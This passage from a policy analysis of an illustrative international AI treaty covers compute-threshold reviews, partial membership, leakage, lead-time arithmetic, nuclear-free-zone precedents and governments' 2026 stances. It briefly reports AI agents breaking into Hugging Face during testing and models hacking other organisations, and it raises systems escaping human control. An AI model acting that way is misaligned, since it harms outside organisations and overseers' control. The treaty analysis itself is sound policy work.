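Provisional application makes most sense for reporting, since a government can often collect information from companies without new legislation. The Doha amendment invited states to apply it provisionally, whereas Article 7 makes this the default and lets a state decline, so a government that did nothing would have to report. Provisional application suits the ceiling less well, because few governments have the power to forbid a training run today, and neither the United States nor China would want to begin applying it before the other. The early reports would be useful, but a signatory could stop them at any time, as Iran did with its inspections.

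> Article 8. The Parties shall review both annexes every six months. A two-thirds vote may change Annex A or the list of required tests. Once Article 3 is in force, a two-thirds vote that includes the United States and China may change the ceiling. Changes bind every Party after 60 days.

The tests belong in an annex because they may become outdated even faster than the figures. A test that was difficult in June 2027 might be useless to evaluators by September 2028. Scholefield and colleagues found some proposals to review compute thresholds every year and others to review them every couple of months. Reviewing every six months is a compromise, since governments need time to gather evidence and consult their companies. On the assumptions above, task length would still almost triple between reviews.

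A change to the ceiling affects military and economic competition, so the two leading states each get a veto over it. They have no veto over the reporting threshold or the tests, because changes to those are much less burdensome. Some parliaments will dislike having to accept new figures without a vote, as American judges disliked having to accept the Montreal Protocol's decisions on methyl bromide. Drafters could reassure them by fixing outer limits in the protocol itself, for example by requiring a formal amendment to lower the Annex A figure below 10²⁴ FLOP.

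If the two leading states cannot agree at a review, the old ceiling stays. The ceiling could instead have a fixed end date, but Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its final months preparing for a much larger run. A ceiling that stays in force by default, however, may become intolerable to a party that sees an outsider catching up. Finke thinks such a party might claim that circumstances had changed so fundamentally that the treaty no longer bound it, which Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention allows in rare cases. A quick vote to raise the ceiling gives that party a better option.

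#### Why a fixed figure ages

A compute threshold can become too low or too high over time. As chips get cheaper, more companies will pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and the secretariat will eventually receive reports about unremarkable models. Governments would then want to raise the threshold. But better methods are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the computing power needed to reach any given ability. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in June 2027 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years later, and the developer of the new model would not have to report it.

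The second problem is already visible. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because its developers selected the training data more carefully. Those results do not show that the two models are equally capable overall.

The unit can also mislead. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer hardware is better suited to running agents. A ceiling on training also does not limit how many copies of an existing model a company can run.

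The parties could handle the two problems separately by setting two thresholds, raising the one for a full evaluation as large runs became routine and lowering the one for a brief report as methods improved. But they could not lower the reporting threshold indefinitely, because once it approached 10²⁴ FLOP, a secret site too small for satellites to find reliably could finish a run of that size in three days. The parties would then have to rely on chip tracking or restrictions on research.

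## Whether a protocol helps without every leading AI state

Under the two-stage rule in the illustrative protocol, ten countries with no frontier developers could bring the reporting duties into force. Whether this would reduce any risk depends on which states stay out and what the members have to do.

### What willing states could gain by starting early

Supporters of an early start expect the institutions to be working by the time the leading states want them. The nuclear test ban offers some precedent. Its signatories built a worldwide monitoring network even though the treaty has never entered into force. But a seismic station in Norway can detect an explosion in North Korea, which never signed the treaty, whereas AI evaluators need access to a model, which only the developer or its government can give them. Without the leading states, a new AI secretariat could practise handling confidential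 reports and approve a list of evaluators, but it would have very few frontier models to test.

An existing treaty also gives a government that changes its mind something to join, but a powerful latecomer may want different terms. Most of the first sixty states to ratify the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention were developing countries. The industrialised states stayed out because they disliked its rules on deep seabed mining. In 1994 the early members agreed to rewrite those rules. Germany, Japan, Britain and France then joined, but the United States still has not. Starting early eventually produced a nearly universal treaty, but the early members had to give up much of what they had won.

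The third argument is that companies will follow a protocol's rules so they can sell in its members' markets. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI got the service restored four weeks later by adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data. Those changes cost little, but when compliance looked harder, companies sometimes kept their products out of a market. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the European Union in 2024, and Apple delayed its AI features there until 2025.

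The seller's government can also stop the sale. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, gives an example from June 2026. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly. The government later lifted both restrictions, but foreign customers had learned that they could lose access at any time, whatever tests they required of the models.

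A market rule also doesn't cover models that are not yet on sale. The OpenAI agents that broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a rule requiring tests before sale would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### What restraint by only some states could cost

When one country restricts an activity, the activity can move to another. Climate economists call this leakage. In 2007 the IPCC reported estimates that for every 100 tonnes of emissions cut by members of the Kyoto Protocol, emissions elsewhere would rise by 5 to 20 tonnes. Leakage in AI could be worse, since a developer can rent a foreign data centre much faster than a steel company can build a foreign mill.

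Drafters can reduce leakage by making the developer's home state responsible as well as the host, as the illustrative protocol does. Governments have started to regulate across borders in a similar way. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These restrictions may be hard to enforce, but if they work, they would make the illustrative protocol's promise of cloud computing worth more to China.

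Opponents also fear handing the lead to less careful developers. That would require a non-party that is both close enough to take the lead and less careful. The record of 2026 makes it hard to judge whether a non-party would be less careful. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" and says attackers are using them. Ranking developers by published incidents alone would be unfair, because a company that discloses nothing looks safer than one that reports its failures.

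A weak protocol might also persuade people that governments have AI under control. Villalobos and Maas note that critics make a similar complaint about voluntary initiatives by small groups of states, which they consider too weak or too exclusive. The biological weapons ban is a possible example, since the Soviet Union joined it in 1975 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which other governments failed to expose for more than a decade. But it is hard to show that they would have exposed the programme sooner without the treaty, or that a weak agreement generally makes governments do less. The vague air pollution convention of 1979, for instance, was followed by eight protocols. The secretariat of a partial AI protocol could at least make its coverage clear by publishing a yearly estimate of how much frontier training took place outside it.

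### How long a seven-month lead lasts

The argument about racing is easiest to test for a protocol that the United States joins and China does not. If American developers stopped completely and Chinese developers continued at their current pace, China would catch up in about seven months, assuming the American lead is as Finke assumes.

Most duties would slow development much less than that. If the parties continue at a fraction *v* of their former speed, a non-party that starts *g* months behind catches up after *g* ÷ (1 − *v*) months. The seven-month gap is an average. Epoch AI has put the gap at 4 to 14 months at different times since 2023, so the table includes both extremes.

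| Effect on the parties' progress | Months until level, starting 4 behind | Starting 7 behind | Starting 14 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops it | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Halves its speed | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| Adds a month to every six-month development cycle | 28 | 49 | 98 |
| Requires reports and security but causes no delay | Never | Never | Never |

Racing is therefore a serious objection to a long halt but a weak one to testing. Even if testing added a month to every development cycle, a seven-month lead would last about four years. The illustrative protocol's 60 days' notice should cause less delay than that, because a developer can give notice while still preparing the run. If the notice did delay development, it would probably do so only once, leaving a lead of about five months.

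This calculation assumes that China's speed stays the same. Some of its progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If half of China's progress depended on following American work, China would need 14 months to catch up after a complete American stop, instead of seven. If researchers and investors moved to China and sped up its progress by a fifth, it would catch up in just under six months. The estimates also compare only models that people outside the companies can examine, and those people don't know how good the unreleased models are.

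Parties also need time to change course. Suppose they take two months to notice that the gap is closing, and the protocol requires Finke's four months' notice to leave. To resume before China catches up, they would have to give notice in the third month of the halt, based on what had happened by the end of the first.

A security duty could even lengthen the lead, since a stolen model lets a rival skip months of work. The parties would then gain from complying even if China never joined. Companies probably need a protocol to make them do this, even though it is in their interest, because security is expensive and slows them down against domestic competitors, while much of the damage from a theft falls on other people.

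Middle powers that joined on their own would have no lead to lose and would worry mainly about access to American models. If China joined without the United States, it would fall further behind, so Beijing has as much reason as Washington to insist that both countries accept any limit together.

### When the danger is the same whoever builds the system

A lead in AI matters most if the danger is a rival's military or economic advantage. A system that escapes human control would threaten Americans wherever its developer is based, so for that danger the question is whether American restraint makes a catastrophe less likely overall.

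Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first very powerful American system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a Chinese system seven months later has a 15% chance. The effect of American restraint depends on whether a safe first system could protect the world from the next one.

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe if the United States continues | If it stops for good |
|---|---|---|
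| Only the first system matters, because a safe one can guard against later ones | 10% | 15% |
| Each system adds its own independent risk | 23.5% | 15% |

On the first assumption, stopping replaces a safer developer with a more dangerous one. But it also delays the first dangerous system by seven months, so it would still be worthwhile if research in that time cut the Chinese system's risk by more than a third. On the second assumption, stopping helps even though China changes nothing, because it leaves one dangerous system instead of two.

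Bessent's view that American companies must stay ahead to defend against Chinese models is close to the first assumption. His view is plausible for cyberattacks, where defenders with the better model may find and repair weaknesses first. It is much less convincing for a system that its own developer cannot control, because nobody has shown that one AI system could reliably contain another. Duties that make the leading developer more careful without delaying it reduce the risk under either assumption, so drafters need not settle this dispute before adopting them.

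### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

States without a dangerous technology have made treaties about it before. Nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties, such as the Treaty of Tlatelolco, can bind a region's countries even if no nuclear-armed state joins. A separate protocol invites the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises to promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members.

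| Zone and treaty | Opened for signature | Nuclear powers that have ratified this promise | Missing as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean, Tlatelolco | 1967 | All five, the last in 1979 | None |
| South Pacific, Rarotonga | 1985 | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States |
| Southeast Asia, Bangkok | 1995 | None | All five |
| Africa, Pelindaba | 1996 | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States |
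| Central Asia, Semipalatinsk | 2006 | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States |

The United States signed the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia, and President Obama sent all three to the Senate, which has not voted on them. The failure to ratify therefore reflects American treaty politics more than any plan to attack the zones' members. In Southeast Asia, the nuclear powers saw the protocol's text as a threat to their submarines and warships. It would restrict the use of nuclear weapons from inside the zone, which includes members' continental shelves and the waters up to 200 nautical miles from their coasts. China, however, has said for years that it is willing to sign.

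One protocol to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone treaty bans nuclear testing in the zone. France, which had been testing at atolls in French Polynesia since 1966, carried out its last test in January 1996 and signed the protocol two months later, together with Britain and the United States. The protocol may have added to the pressure on France from boycotts and protests, but France accepted the ban only when it had no more tests planned.

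Nuclear-weapon-free zones have still been worth having. Argentina and Brazil both had reason to fear the other's nuclear programme, and the Latin American treaty, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, gave them a set of rules to return to in the 1990s. But the nuclear powers mostly promised not to do things they had little intention of doing, and no zone has reduced an arsenal. Their promises were also open to differing interpretations. During the 1982 Falklands War, Britain sent ships carrying nuclear depth charges towards the islands. When it acknowledged this in 2003, it maintained that it had not broken the treaty.

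In an AI version of a nuclear-weapon-free zone, member states could supervise every large training run on their own territory, and a protocol could invite the United States and China to warn members about incidents that might reach them. This could matter in a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which plans to host very large data centres. But while a nuclear-weapon-free zone keeps the weapons themselves at a distance, keeping frontier training out of Kenya would do almost nothing for Kenyans' safety, because a model trained in Texas can attack a hospital in Nairobi over the internet.

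### Can middle powers lead?

Middle powers are countries with considerable economic or diplomatic influence that do not lead in AI. On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which he had launched with Norway's prime minister. Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, and they wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems reached certain capabilities.

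Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the call as "just a call to action", though perhaps a promising one. It is not a draft treaty. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it sets no technical thresholds and creates no agency, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has separately promised to lead work on a global agreement, and his government is considering a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents.

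In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members put pressure on companies by making access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. They also want governments to share laboratories and to agree on safety rules in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the September call by the time LaForge and Orr wrote.

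This plan is more promising than a simple appeal because it depends on something its members control. It also needs large economies such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, which were not among the first signatories of the September call. On 15 November, India, Japan and South Korea were among nine partners that signed a US-led declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had all signed the September call, also signed the declaration. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow.

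Nothing in the two documents prevents a country from signing both, but a government that has just promised to help secure American supply chains is unlikely to threaten them a year later to obtain safety tests. Winter-Levy et al. argue that control over an essential part of the supply chain would help a middle power in almost every future they consider, mainly because it makes the United States reluctant to cut that country off. A country may have to choose whether to use this influence to keep its access or to demand safer models.

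Other critics doubt that the middle powers have enough influence. The columnist Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), considers them already dangerously dependent and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that although no middle power can match the United States or China alone, together they can still keep some freedom to choose their technology.

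Rachman's doubts seem well founded if the aim is to limit training in the United States. They apply less to a common testing standard or a shared incident register, which middle powers can create with their current influence. Canada and Norway have also agreed to explore working together on frontier models designed around safety, according to the Government of Norway (2026). Such a model would give their evaluators one of their own to test, but if it were competitive, it would also add another developer to the race.

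### Where governments and developers stood in December 2026

The United States was the clearest opponent of binding international limits. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He also called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. His administration preferred promises from companies. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

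China has spoken more warmly about cooperation. President Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But Xi did not sign the September call, and the Indian commentary *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (The Tribune, 2026) observed that Beijing was "conceding nothing on capability".

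The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These arrangements are close to the reporting stage of the illustrative protocol, but they do not oblige either government to report anything.

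Their latest exchange, in Shenzhen, produced one specific result, which Bessent described as an agreement between the two presidents that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which would leave out many smaller decisions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The Tribune pointed out that the American and Soviet officials who opened a hotline in 1963 knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has agreed on what counts as an AI incident. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

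The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI by law, with its AI Act and its ratification of the Council of Europe's convention. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call. But the Commission was expected to join the American supply-chain declaration, and few EU member states seem ready to confront Washington.

Several leading developers say they want a slower pace. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the first step alone, that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised to match it, and that Elon Musk had endorsed the essay. Staff and founders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed the 2025 appeal for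 AI red lines, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The appeal asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but there was no sign of one at the start of December.

Companies that have already invited evaluators in would lose little by accepting a protocol that required their competitors to do the same. Their statements are weaker evidence that they would accept a limit on training, since none has offered to stop while a rival continues.

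### Conditions for a useful partial protocol

If neither the United States nor China joins, a protocol can help with incidents, testing and skills, but it cannot slow frontier development much. If the United States joins without China, many more duties become worthwhile.

| Duty | Only middle powers join | The United States also joins, but China does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | Some value, mostly about harm inside member states | High value, because most frontier developers are covered |
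| Protecting models from theft | Little value, with few frontier models to protect | High value, and may lengthen the lead |
| Testing before sale | Useful if the joint market is large and companies stay in it | Useful, and can also cover models in development |
| A delay much shorter than the lead | No direct effect | Acceptable if parties can end it quickly |
| A long halt or a low ceiling | No direct effect | Likely to fail unless China also stops |

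The entries for testing assume that members act together and can withstand lost access and American retaliation. If members would give in within weeks, announcing the rule could leave them worse off, because companies would not take the next rule seriously.

For a long halt, the members' lead over China matters more than how many members there are. Even if sixty countries joined the United States in a halt, China would catch up in about seven months unless the members could also slow it by withholding chips. A halt without China makes sense mainly for governments that think each new system adds its own risk, or that a few months of research would make the next one much safer. Other governments would do better to write the halt into the protocol now and have it take effect only once both the United States and China have joined.
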